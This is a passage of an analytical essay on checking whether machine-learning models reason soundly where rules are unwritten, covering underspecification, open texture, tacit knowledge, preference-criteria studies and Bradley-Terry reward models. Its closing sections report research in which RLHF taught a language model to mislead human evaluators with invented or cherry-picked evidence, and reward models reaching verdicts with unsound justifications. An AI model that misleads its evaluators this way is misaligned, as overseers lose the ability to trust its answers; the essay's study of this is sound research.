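Ma and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by preferring the simplest rule that fits. This requires no expert, so it would be a serious alternative to domain knowledge if it worked everywhere. They formally measure a rule's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that expresses it. No general procedure can compute this length, so they have a language model judge whether a solver found the simplest rule, an unnecessarily complicated one, or no valid rule.

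A preference for simplicity suits puzzles whose makers had a neat rule in mind, but it suits law less well. If a benefit has six conditions, a simpler rule with four can still account for ordinary decisions almost perfectly. Anyone willing to attribute the few mismatches to clerical errors would wrongly choose the simpler rule.

A good deal of evidence supports the second premise. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on new cases of the kind it trained on. Which model it returns then depends on choices that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed. They found this problem in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. Models that differed only in such choices did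 about equally well on ordinary tests but diverged on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe behaviour that ordinary tests leave out.

The benefit experiments fit this pattern. In each of 50 runs, Steging and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on 50,000 ordinary cases. The standard deviation of the networks' accuracy was 0.05 percentage points on ordinary cases, but 5.6 points on the age-gender set. Each run also used newly generated data, so the networks' random starting weights may not explain all the spread. Still, a test on ordinary cases could hardly have identified the networks that handled age better.

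Sometimes a model predicts better by relying on a wrong reason, which is a different problem from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had made around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink could carry information missing from the rest of the picture, so a model that ignored it would have scored lower on that data. When a task is underspecified, a sound model would score just as well, but nothing in the training procedure favours it.

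The third premise follows from what a test is. D'Amour and colleagues design their stress tests around a contract, which they define as "an explicit statement of expected predictor behavior". A related term in software engineering is the test oracle, which is whatever a tester uses to decide whether an output is correct. For a payroll program, the tester can work out one employee's wages by hand. Nobody can work out the correct output of a program that simulates the climate in 2100, but a tester can still reject negative rainfall or check whether the outputs for related inputs relate as they should. The lack of a way to determine the correct output is called the test oracle problem.

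Steging and colleagues compare their dedicated test sets to unit tests, which assumes an oracle, or source of correct answers. In their experiments, the known rule is the oracle. Ma and colleagues have a language model write each rule as a program, then run the program to get the correct answers. An open domain has no such program. A teacher can still mark a new essay, so people's judgements may serve as an oracle for whole cases. But a mark for the whole essay doesn't identify a second essay that differs from the first only in the quality of its argument.

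### Could new data take the place of knowledge?

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives an example that seems to support it. If the training pictures show cars in cities and birds in the countryside, a model can classify them by shape or by background. A picture of a bird in a street would separate the two features, but only for someone who knows that "bird" refers to the shape. For traffic signs, or for outlining regions in medical images, it could make sense to prioritise colour or texture over shape. When two features predict the labels equally well, the data cannot determine which one the task is about.

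However, finding the picture of the bird in the street may not require domain knowledge. Teney and colleagues train several models on the same data and penalise them for responding to the same features. In one of their examples, three models gave the same answers to most questions about a set of pictures but relied on different parts of the pictures. A tester could collect the cases on which such models disagree without understanding the task. Premise 4 therefore overstates the need for domain knowledge, at least in choosing the cases.

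The technique can only reveal a difference between rules that some of the models have learned. Bench-Capon's three networks all accepted everybody when he varied distance and patient type, so comparing them would have revealed nothing about that condition, although he had not trained them to differ. Disagreement between models also doesn't show which one is right. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that someone must supply a way to choose, such as domain expertise or validation data from a different setting.

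A stronger objection is that data from a different setting can expose flawed reasoning without any domain rules. Suppose the benefit office adds decisions from a remote region where most applicants live more than 50 miles from the hospital. Among applicants with in-patient spouses, a model that ignores distance would accept many whom the officials there had refused. Its accuracy would drop, even if nobody had thought of the distance condition. New web pages exposed the flaw in the Christian-or-atheist classifier in much the same way.

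Domain knowledge may enter the method unnoticed, through the choice of setting and through the labels. Choosing a setting can draw on such knowledge but doesn't strictly require it. D'Amour and colleagues describe tests that change the cases in one specific way, such as adding noise to pictures, and a tester who does this must know that noise doesn't turn a bird into a car. Similarly, someone who picks out the remote region probably suspects that distance matters. But a tester who gathered decisions from every region in the country would include the remote one without suspecting anything.

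The point about the labels is stronger, since the new decisions revealed the model's error only because the officials had applied the distance condition. If they had ignored it too, the model would have agreed with them and its accuracy would have stayed high. But officials can apply a condition without being able to state it, and many experienced ones decide files correctly without being able to say exactly how.

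The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that, in an open domain, people's decisions about new cases can reveal that a model's rationale is unsound. These decisions can't show which element the model got wrong, because nobody has separated the elements. Good results in ten regions also don't guarantee good results in another.

Someone might then be able to work out the missing rule from the decisions. *Aligning designed and learning systems for responsible hybrid intelligence*, a Utrecht University project page, describes a project that plans to study how much of the knowledge used in reasoning can be recovered from data, and whether it can be recovered correctly. The project plans to use artificial data with a known structure so that researchers can check the recovered rule against the real one.

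### When the rules are complete

Neural networks were attractive in law because, as Bench-Capon explains, they seemed to need only a body of decided cases, not someone who understood the domain. But checking a network's reasons requires such a person. A tester who has all five kinds of knowledge can state the complete rule and write a program that applies it, which Steging and colleagues concede would serve her better than a network.

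The method is still worth using in at least two situations. In the first, the rules are complete but the facts are hard to extract from the text. A program that applies the benefit rules can't process the letter about the two buses, but a language model can, and dedicated sets of artificial letters would help to show whether it applies the right conditions. The office could also have the language model extract the facts and leave the decision to the program. Steging and colleagues cite several hybrid systems that combine language models with formal logic. The office would then no longer need to test whether the model had learned the rule, but would still need to test whether it extracted the facts correctly.

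In the second situation, people can state part of the rule but not enough to write the program. For example, nobody can write a program that settles every negligence case, but a tester can describe one shopkeeper who leaves a cellar hatch open in a dark corridor and another who closes it. A model that holds both liable, or neither, fails the test. If it decides both cases correctly, the tester has some evidence that it responds to this precaution, but she doesn't know how it would treat the farmer with the unfenced pond.

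## Why can some domain knowledge not be written down, and how much is missing?

No statute or judgment settles whether the farmer must fence his pond. The right way to fill a gap like that depends on why it exists.

Domain knowledge is often unwritten because nobody has done the work of writing it down. The model of Article 6 exists only because people built it, and a benefit office whose officials decide by experience could probably record much of their practice by paying someone to interview them. In other fields the experts disagree, so each could state a standard, but no single statement would fit them all. Standards also change, so an editor's account of what made a good front page in 2015 would mislead a tester today. And some knowledge may be impossible to turn into a rule that someone else could apply, however much the experts are interviewed.

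Money can fix the first problem. A tester can handle disagreement by picking one school of thought and saying so, and she can handle change by revising her test cases. But if the knowledge can't be put into words, an open domain stays open no matter how much anyone spends. The four situations look alike to the tester, because in each of them she asks for the rule and doesn't get one. Philosophers have made several arguments that some knowledge can't be put into words, and these arguments don't all prove the same thing.

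### Open texture

One argument is that definitions can't cover every possible case. Shapiro and Roberts, in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, trace it to the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's 1945 contribution to a symposium on verifiability. According to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023), he claimed that however tightly people define an expression, there remain possible situations, perhaps remote ones, in which the question of whether it applies has no right answer. Waismann called this the porosity of concepts, and William Kneale suggested "open texture" as the English term. One of Waismann's examples is a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. No definition of "cat" settles whether such an animal is still a cat, because nobody expected such a thing. Waismann thought that more precise rules could remove ordinary vagueness but not open texture,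 because, as Margalit explains in *Open Texture*, nobody can foresee every situation in which the question might come up.

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. If biologists could examine Waismann's giant creature and discover that it was a cat, then there was a right answer all along and people just didn't know it. We would need more research to fill that gap, but if the meaning of "cat" left the question open, we would have to decide whether the word applies.

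The legal philosopher Hart gave the best-known legal example in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). A rule forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. It plainly forbids a car, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart held that rules have a core of clear applications surrounded by a penumbra of uncertain ones. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he adopted Waismann's term for this, "open texture". Bench-Capon's paper on the hospital-visit benefit also uses the term in its title.

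A tester could build a test set for Hart's rule from cars and vans, which the rule covers, and people on foot, whom it doesn't. She couldn't include a bicycle, because nobody has settled the right answer. If the lawmakers never thought about bicycles, interviewing them wouldn't reveal one, and someone would still have to decide what the rule should cover.

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, attacked the idea that a rule has a core of clear cases. Suppose some patriots want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is far from obvious that the rule against vehicles forbids the memorial. According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller used the example to insist that a rule's language could never determine a legal outcome by itself. That is probably too strong. The memorial is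 puzzling only because the rule's wording covers the truck but its likely purpose doesn't. Wording and purpose agree when a commuter drives across the grass, and a tester can build her cases from examples like that.

Open texture therefore explains less about open domains than one might expect. It means that no rule settles every case, but a rule can still settle nearly all of them. For example, some hospitals now run "virtual wards", which treat patients at home under remote supervision. Bench-Capon's rule for the hospital-visit benefit doesn't settle whether such a patient is an in-patient or how far away the hospital is, but his test cases work without an answer. "Argues well" poses a different problem, because a tester has difficulty stating even its core.

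### Tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave an argument that fits essay marking better. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a face they know among a million others, but usually can't say how. Polanyi argues that this is true even when the police help a witness assemble a likeness from pictures of noses and mouths, because the witness must still match the pictures to a remembered face and can't say how to do that. *Personal Knowledge* (1958) gives the example of cyclists, who keep their balance by steering along a series of curves. For a given angle of imbalance, the curvature must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and reading it doesn't teach anyone to ride.

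The strongest objection comes from the example itself. The cyclist can't state the rule, but Polanyi has just stated it. An expert's inability to explain a skill doesn't show that an outside observer couldn't work out the rule. Polanyi's point still holds for teaching someone to ride, but a tester doesn't need to ride. She could use the formula to check whether a robot steers correctly, even if it came from a physicist rather than a cyclist.

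The sociologist Harry Collins accepts much of this objection. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) separates three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could tell but don't, perhaps because they keep it secret or don't realise that others lack it. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, depends on the workings of human bodies and brains, and scientists could in principle state it. Collins thinks only the third kind, collective tacit knowledge, resists being put into words, because it belongs to a society and individuals acquire it by taking part. A cyclist riding in traffic, for example, has to know when a driver's glance means "go ahead" and how much pushing-in other people will tolerate, and both differ between cities and change over time.

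It may be possible to state this third kind too. A patient observer could write down how cyclists and drivers in Amsterdam treat each other this year. Her account would be incomplete and would go out of date, but then collective knowledge would be partly unfinished work and partly a changing standard. Collins could reply that every list of conventions depends on a reader who already knows when an exception is reasonable. This is a serious reply, but it is about whether writing anything down can ever be enough, which is a different question from whether some knowledge lacks a written form.

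### Rules that need a reader

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised that question in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A pupil has learned to continue a series by adding two, and his teacher has tested him on numbers up to 1,000. When told to go on, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012, and believes he is doing the same as before. The teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil can understand the new explanation in his own way too. The examples in the number puzzles failed to fix the rule, and here even stating the rule doesn't seem to fix what it requires.

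Saul Kripke developed this into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He argued that no fact about a person's past calculations or intentions settles that they meant addition and not some other function that has given the same results so far. On his reading of Wittgenstein, an answer is correct because a community agrees on it. Critics such as John McDowell reply that the puzzle arises only if understanding a rule always means interpreting it, an assumption that Wittgenstein rejected.

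A tester has a more practical objection, which is that the argument applies to "60 for women, 65 for men" as much as to "argues well", so it can't explain why she can build a test set for the first but not the second. The difference must lie in how far people with the same training apply each phrase in the same way, which varies and which researchers can measure. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. Having inspectors review each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

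### Three models of the same preferences

None of these arguments shows how much knowledge is missing in a given field, but Spangher and colleagues try to measure something close to it. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields: code, mathematics, law and policy, academic papers, journalism, fiction and humour. They also have data on how people received each text, for example whether a conference accepted a paper or how many readers voted for a joke. They count 317 million such judgements, of which about 16 million are individually recorded decisions and nearly all the rest are totals of votes and other reactions. The researchers used only choices that people had already made in the ordinary course of things, and asked nobody for an opinion.

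From this material they built 42 prediction tasks, each of which asks a model to tell the texts that people favoured from those they did not. The comparison uses up to three models per task:

- The program model uses only checks that a computer can run, such as whether a code change makes a failing test pass.
- The criteria model adds criteria in plain English. One for stories is that "micro-tension keeps pages turning". A language model reads each text and scores it on one criterion at a time, and a trained model combines the scores.
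- The full model is a language model trained directly on the texts and the outcomes. It can use any pattern it finds, whether or not anyone could describe it. The researchers also trained a version that sees the criterion scores, and report whichever version did better.

If the full model predicts better than the criteria model, it captures something about people's preferences that the written criteria lack. The difference in their predictive performance is the articulability gap. Only 28 of the 42 tasks have a usable full model, so the findings about gaps are based on those 28.

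The researchers measure prediction by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen favoured text a higher score than a randomly chosen other text. For example, if a model gives three popular stories scores of 9, 7 and 4, and two unpopular ones 5 and 2, it scores the popular story higher in five of the six possible pairs, so its AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect model scores 1.

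Because guessing already earns 0.5, the researchers subtract it before comparing models:

articulated share = (AUC of the criteria model − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

One task uses a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to the same prompt and readers vote on them. The criteria model had an AUC of 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Chance is 0.5, so the criteria model achieved 0.165 of the full model's 0.292 improvement over chance, which makes the articulated share 57%. The criteria missed the other 43% of that improvement. The program model had an AUC of 0.609, which gives a share of 37%.

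This share is relative to one particular full model. That model's AUC of 0.792 is far from perfect, and the calculation does not measure the parts of readers' preferences that the model also missed. A better full model would lower the share even if the criteria stayed the same.

### Would more criteria close the gap?

A gap might simply mean that the researchers hadn't found enough criteria. Language models proposed criteria in rounds, after seeing texts that people had and hadn't favoured. To estimate what further rounds would add, the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. If the latest sample still contains many new species, many more probably remain.

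In the last round for story upvotes, 36.7% of the proposals were new. The whole search had raised the AUC by 0.015. The researchers assume that the search finds valuable criteria first, so undiscovered criteria would add no more to the AUC, relative to how often the search would propose them, than those already found. Undiscovered criteria could then add at most 0.015 × 0.367 / 0.633, or about 0.009, which would bring the criteria model to 0.674, still well below 0.792.

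They tested the estimate by cutting seven searches short at various rounds and comparing the predicted limit with the gains that followed. According to the appendix, the limit held at 18 of 30 cut-off points, although according to a footnote in the main text it held at all 30. It held more often later in the searches, at 13 of 16 points from the third round on.

A tougher check came from running other published methods for finding criteria. For story upvotes, adding their criteria raised the AUC from 0.665 to 0.703, a gain of 0.038 and about four times the estimated maximum. Gains exceeded the maximum, by varying amounts, on ten of the 13 tasks where the researchers could make the comparison. The estimate evidently limits only what more of the same search would find, so a different search can exceed it. Spangher and colleagues respond by pooling the criteria from all the methods and adding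 the estimated remainder. Across the 13 tasks, this cuts the average missing share from 38% to 21%. The gap nearly disappears on two of them, the BBC's most-read articles and comments that led to a change in a proposed regulation.

No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study. The researchers acknowledge that a rubric written by someone who knows a field's practice might include what the automatic searches missed. They tested other ways to strengthen the criteria model, but rewriting the instructions to suit each scoring model added at most 0.05, and changing how the scores were combined made almost no difference.

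### Is the full model picking up something irrelevant?

The full model could also predict too well, because it can use any giveaway in the text, like the header lines that helped the Christian-or-atheist classifier. The researchers therefore listed features they considered spurious and removed their influence from the full model's scores. For stories they listed 70, including the density of blank lines and the number of dialogue marks.

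This lowered the full model's AUC on story upvotes from 0.792 to 0.737. The published articulated share of 57% uses the uncleaned 0.792, and the appendix's 0.737 raises it to 70%. The main text describes the score as falling towards 0.73, which would make the share 72%. Neither the published share nor the higher one is simply correct. A longer story may also be a better one, so removing the influence of length also removes some genuine quality, and the researchers treat the cleaned score as a lower bound.

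The table shows how much the story-upvote result depends on these choices. "All criteria" means the pooled criteria plus the estimated remainder.

| Criteria model | Full model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|
| Original criteria, 0.665 | Uncleaned, 0.792 | 57% |
| Original criteria, 0.665 | Cleaned, 0.737 | 70% |
| All criteria, 0.712 | Uncleaned, 0.792 | 73% |
| All criteria, 0.712 | Cleaned, 0.737 | 89% |

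The last row combines two analyses that the paper keeps separate, and it corrects only the full model for spurious features, so it is best read as a generous upper estimate. The researchers prefer a different check, in which they gave a model both the criteria and the spurious features, then added the full model's score. Adding that score still raised the AUC by 0.099.

Timing is a bigger worry for this task. A story's posting time and position in the thread predict its votes with an AUC of 0.829, which is higher than the full model achieves from the text. When the researchers allowed for timing, the gap between the full and criteria models fell from 0.097 to 0.037. When they instead compared stories at similar positions, the gap fell by only about 30%. Some of what the full model learned about popular stories may therefore be how to recognise those posted early. Timing mattered much less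 on four other tasks that the researchers checked this way.

### Differences between fields and within them

Spangher and colleagues report averages by field for 19 tasks. The averages use the original criteria and the uncleaned full models, so the missing shares are on the high side. The last column gives the range across tasks within each field.

| Field | Tasks | Average missing share | Range across tasks |
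|---|---|---|---|
| Academic peer review | 3 | 39% | 36–42% |
| Creative writing | 2 | 39% | 34–43% |
| Humour | 3 | 15% | 13–19% |
| Code | 4 | 14% | 8–28% |
| Comments on US regulations | 2 | 14% | 12–15% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 12% | 5–26% |
| Press releases | 1 | 11% | – |

The averages for code and mathematics cover tasks with very different results. When someone offers a reward for the best answer to a programming question, the criteria miss only 8% of what the full model predicts about who gets it. When a project's maintainers decide whether to accept a change to their code, the criteria miss 28%, close to the figure for how many followers a serial novel attracts. "Programming" is therefore too broad a category to classify as an open domain or not.

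In mathematics, too, correctness may have little to do with which answers people choose. Programs that check formulas and proofs barely predicted which answer a questioner would accept, with an AUC of 0.55 at most. Written criteria, such as having no jumps between steps, did better.

The researchers had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words, but the criteria captured about 85% of what the full model predicted. However, one of the strongest criteria for jokes was "virality/shareability", and a language model that scores a joke for shareability is more or less predicting whether people will like it. The criterion is written down, but the scoring model has to supply most of the knowledge, much as Wittgenstein's pupil has to supply an understanding of "add two".

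### Why is the rest missing?

Some of the study's further experiments help to separate the four reasons why knowledge stays unwritten.

Disagreement between Reddit communities accounts for much of one large gap. Moderators remove posts that break their community's norms. One criteria model fitted to four communities that favour long posts had an AUC of 0.606, against 0.889 for the full model. When the researchers fitted the same criteria to each community separately, the AUC rose to between 0.696 and 0.837. The communities apparently weighted the criteria differently, so pooling them made each one's standards look harder to state than they were. This explanation doesn't generalise, because splitting eight other tasks by government agency, genre or subject area didn't close the gap in any of them.

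Changing standards also matter in some domains. A full model trained only on jokes up to 2018 did worse on jokes from 2019 and 2020 than one trained on all years, and its lead over the criteria model shrank from 0.060 to 0.007. A full model trained on older press releases did worse than the criteria model. Most of what these full models had learned beyond the criteria was evidently short-lived, though they also had less training data. The older full models kept most of their lead on conference acceptances, papers chosen for conference talks and the BBC's most-read articles. The criteria models did almost as well when trained only on older data.

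Sometimes the missing knowledge is about other texts. Whether a paper will be cited more than its contemporaries depends partly on what else people were publishing, and a scoring model that reads one abstract at a time has no information about that. The researchers gave the criteria model a crude memory of how the most similar papers in the training data had fared. This closed 46% of the gap for citations, the largest effect of any such attempt, but none of the gap for joke votes.

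One experiment gives direct evidence on whether the missing knowledge can be written down. A language model wrote a 60-word description of each story without seeing the votes or the criteria, and the researchers trained a new full model on the descriptions alone. With about 77,000 descriptions, it reached an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained on the same number of stories. The descriptions preserved 77% of the full model's advantage over the criteria. They mostly covered plot and tone. In a smaller trial, removing all evaluative language from them made almost no difference.

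So ordinary sentences describing each story can express most of what the criteria missed, but nobody has written a general rule for telling which of those sentences matter. The result doesn't show that such a rule is easy to find, and the model that wrote the descriptions may have used some judgement in choosing what to mention. But the result is evidence against the idea that the missing 43% consists mainly of qualities that can't be put into words.

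Attempts to name the missing qualities have had little success. The BBC headline "Aphantasia: A life without mental images" was among the most read. The full model gave this outcome a probability of 0.62, while the criteria model gave it 0.10. Readers who compared many such cases noticed that the criteria undervalued oddities and explainers. But when the researchers added criteria based on observations like this, the gap narrowed on only six of 15 tasks, and never by more than 0.025.

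### More judges, larger gaps

If Collins is right that some knowledge belongs to groups, the gap may be larger where more people take part in a judgement. Spangher and colleagues find this pattern across the 28 tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.46 between the number of people behind each outcome and the size of the gap. The median gap is 0.047 AUC where a crowd votes and 0.022 where editors or juries pick a few winners. For academic papers, the articulated share falls from 64% for selection as a conference highlight to 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations.

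The correlation is fairly weak evidence for Collins. As the researchers note, the number of judges mostly reflects the type of decision, since one person accepts an answer, a handful review a paper, and a crowd votes. These decisions also differ in other ways, such as whether anybody has to defend them, and an editor who must justify a choice has a reason to rely on criteria she can state. The gap also tends to be larger for more predictable tasks, because two models have more room to differ when there is more to predict. Prize juries' decisions are hard for any model to predict, which would keep their gaps small regardless of how much the juries rely on tacit knowledge.

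Spangher and colleagues say they haven't shown that the gap is tacit knowledge as a person holds it. Their evidence comes from ruling out other explanations, such as poor criteria or a weak scoring model, and it doesn't separate somatic from collective tacit knowledge. Their caution seems right, because the gap is a difference between two trained models and shrinks when someone finds better criteria.

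It still has practical consequences. The researchers took groups of competing texts from which people had chosen some, and checked whether the text each model ranked highest was among those chosen. The full model matched the human choice more often than the criteria model on 13 of 16 tasks. When the two models picked different papers in a group as the one that would be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often.

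### Preferences are not reasons

The study measures how well models predict people's choices between whole texts, not whether the models or people chose for sound reasons. A full model that recognises early posts can use that to predict votes without learning what makes a story good. The criteria have the same weakness, because the researchers kept those that helped to predict the outcome. An articulated share of 100% would mean only that written criteria predict people's choices, good or bad, as well as the full model does.

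A criterion can be articulated without being explicit enough for rationale evaluation. A tester can build a pair of cases from the age condition, but not from "micro-tension keeps pages turning". If she asked a writer to remove the tension from a story, the pacing and probably the dialogue would change too, and nobody has stated how much tension a good story needs or when it can do without. The trade-offs between criteria are captured only in the trained model that combines the scores, not in words. For stories, then, 57% probably overstates how much of readers' judgement a tester could turn into dedicated test sets.

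## Can human preference replace a written account of good reasoning?

The readers who voted on stories knew something about good stories that nobody had written down, and a model trained on their votes learned part of it. A tester who can't state what good reasoning is might try the same method. Without writing any rules, she could show people two rationales for the same decision, ask which is better, and train a model on their choices.

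Developers already train language models on human preferences, usually between whole answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers, and developers train a reward model to predict these choices. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

### Turning choices into scores

A record of which rationale people chose, without their reasons, is a preference signal. Most developers turn such records into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each rationale a score, r, and assumes that the probability of a reader preferring rationale a to rationale b depends only on the difference between their scores:

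P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If a scores 1.1 more than b, exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, and the probability is 1/1.33, or 75%. If b also scores 1.1 more than c, then a scores 2.2 more than c, and the formula predicts that 90% of readers would prefer a to c, even if nobody has compared them.

In practice, developers have to estimate the scores from the choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe the standard procedure, which is to find the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If 75 of 100 readers chose a over b, with no other evidence, the best-fitting difference between their scores is ln(75/25), or about 1.1. A reward model is a neural network that takes a text as input and outputs such a score, so it can also score rationales that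 no reader has seen.

Only the differences between scores are meaningful because, as Pukdee and colleagues point out, adding the same number to every score changes no prediction. No fixed score can therefore serve as the threshold for a sound rationale. If a tester collected only bad rationales, one of them would still rank highest.

The model also assumes that a single scale can represent everybody's choices. No scale can do this if readers prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), such cycles occur when different attributes dominate different comparisons. For instance, readers might choose a over b because a is clearer, but c over a because c is more thorough. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) found more cyclic disagreement than chance would produce in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two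 language models. No set of scores could therefore fit the votes exactly.

### Which part of the rationale decided?

Suppose there are two written rationales for giving an essay the same high mark. The first cites the essay's answer to an obvious counterargument and includes a supporting quotation. The second cites the essay's range of sources. If 75% of readers prefer the first rationale, it scores 1.1 higher, whether they preferred it for the counterargument, the quotation or its neater prose. A model trained on this score could learn to write neatly without learning that counterarguments matter.

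To split the score into a sum over elements of a rationale, the tester needs a list of those elements and a way to recognise them in a text. In an open domain she has neither. For example, mentioning the counterargument might add 0.8 and the quotation 0.3. When two rationales differ only in the quotation, about 57% of readers should then prefer the one that has it. She could estimate both weights from enough choices between rationales with different combinations of the two, but only if someone had first recorded which rationales mention a counterargument and which contain a quotation.

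A neural network can find its own features. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the version of Bradley-Terry that scores texts from feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that a network computes from each text. But the weights then depend on how the network happens to divide up the text. The network could replace the separate features for the counterargument and the quotation with their sum, weighted 0.55, and their difference, weighted 0.25. Every rationale would get the same score as before, so both versions would predict the same choices, and we couldn't tell from those choices which version describes what readers cared about. A weighted sum may also be the wrong form. In the hospital-visit benefit, living far away counts for some applicants and against others, so distance has no single weight.

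Asking readers why they chose an answer may not reveal what decided the choice, so a tester who wants to know which element mattered can't rely on their answers alone. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and then justify their choices. In 200 cases, the justification page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, and they failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. Shown the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information". Some of the other justifications still matched the original choice, so people had not always lost track of what they liked. A stated reason can also be a good reason even if it played no part in the choice.

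A near-even split between readers is also ambiguous because the two rationales may be about equally good, or one may have a serious flaw that few readers notice. Xing models the log-odds of a choice, which in Bradley-Terry is the score difference, as η + βΔ. Δ is the difference in quality that a reader would find after weighing everything relevant, β reflects how much attention the reader gives to that difference, and η covers habits such as favouring whichever text comes first. If η is zero, an observed score difference of 0.1 could mean that Δ is 0.1 and β is 1, or that Δ is 2 and β is 0.05. Xing proves that choices alone can't separate the three quantities, however many choices there are.

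Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose rationale A is better than B, and B is better than C. B and C follow the same steps, so readers easily see where C goes wrong, and 88% prefer B. A takes a different route, which makes it hard to compare with either, so only 52% prefer it to B and 55% to C. The majority prefers the better rationale in every pair. But if equally many readers judge each pair, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the rationales by their average share of the votes. B averages 68% and A averages 53.5%, so B ranks first. Xing gives an example with the same structure.

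### What predicts people's choices between rationales?

*Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) investigates which qualities make people prefer one rationale to another. The researchers listed 12 attributes from earlier research: faithfulness, hallucination, repetition, informativeness, plausibility, self-consistency, consistency with the source, grammar, arithmetic accuracy, conciseness, completeness and correctness. They used 1,367 questions from Chatbot Arena and 80 from MT-Bench, a smaller set of test questions, both with human votes on pairs of answers. Three language models scored the answers on every attribute, and three of the researchers scored a random sample. The researchers then trained a model to predict the human votes from the scores, and used SHAP to estimate how much each attribute contributed to the predictions.

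Correctness, plausibility and completeness were the best predictors. Two sets of questions and four sources of scores gave eight lists of the five most influential attributes. Correctness is in all eight, completeness in seven and plausibility in five. The emphasis on correctness is reassuring, but the emphasis on plausibility is less so, because the study defines it as sounding right "regardless of truth". Faithfulness, which readers can hardly judge from the text, is in only one list.

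The finer details are less stable. On MT-Bench, informativeness made an answer more likely to win according to two sets of scores and less likely according to the other two. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since there were only 80 questions. The three researchers who scored the sample also didn't measure how much they agreed.

The study covers only mathematical and logical questions, which is a more important limitation here than its sample size. A scorer can check whether a calculation is correct, but could not score the "correctness" of a rationale for an essay mark without already knowing what makes an essay good. Li and colleagues could divide preference into parts because they started with a list of parts, and the most useful one, correctness, is explicit in mathematics. Researchers could still run the same analysis in an open domain, but "correctness" would mean whatever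 the scorer believed.

A reward model can also use bad reasoning to predict preferences correctly. Some reward models write out a justification before they choose, and *R-Align* (2026) used Gemini-3-Pro to compare these justifications with reference judgements. One such model, RRM-32B, picked the right answer with an unsound justification at rates between 36.7% and 62.4% on three benchmarks, and Qwen3-14B did so at rates between 20.1% and 40.0%. A written justification is only indirect evidence of what determines a model's choice. Still, a tester who used a reward model in place of the missing rules would need to test the reward model's reasoning too.

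### What preference can carry

Preference still has an advantage over written criteria, because people can recognize good reasoning without being able to explain what makes it good. A tester who throws away their choices because nobody can explain them is discarding evidence. Choices are also easy to collect, since people find choosing the better of two texts far easier than giving each a consistent mark.

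A tester can use a preference score without breaking it down into criteria. Suppose experienced teachers compare a model's rationales for essay marks with those of their colleagues, without knowing which are which, and choose the colleagues' rationales 90% of the time. Something is wrong with the model's rationales, even if no teacher can name it. The tester might also try to extract criteria from the choices. If the teachers preferred the model's rationales, the result would be harder to interpret. It would show that teachers like what the model wrote, but a model that actually marks essays by length could also write rationales they like.

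How much weight even the first result deserves depends on whether people prefer rationales because they are good.

### When wrong reasoning convinces people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that human preference may not be able to replace a written account of good reasoning. The researchers trained a small language model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. Human evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. After training, the model was hardly more accurate, but the rate at which evaluators accepted its wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The evaluators reported that the trained model invented or cherry-picked evidence.

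ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found serious problems in the experiment's code. The reward model received the question, the answers and the argument, but not the story. The language model received a story cut so short that it lacked the answer in 86–88% of cases. Neither model could learn much about truth, so they could only learn about persuasion. The critics repeated the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model, full stories and a newer language model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human part or test the other reward model, and they accept that RLHF can in principle teach a model to mislead.

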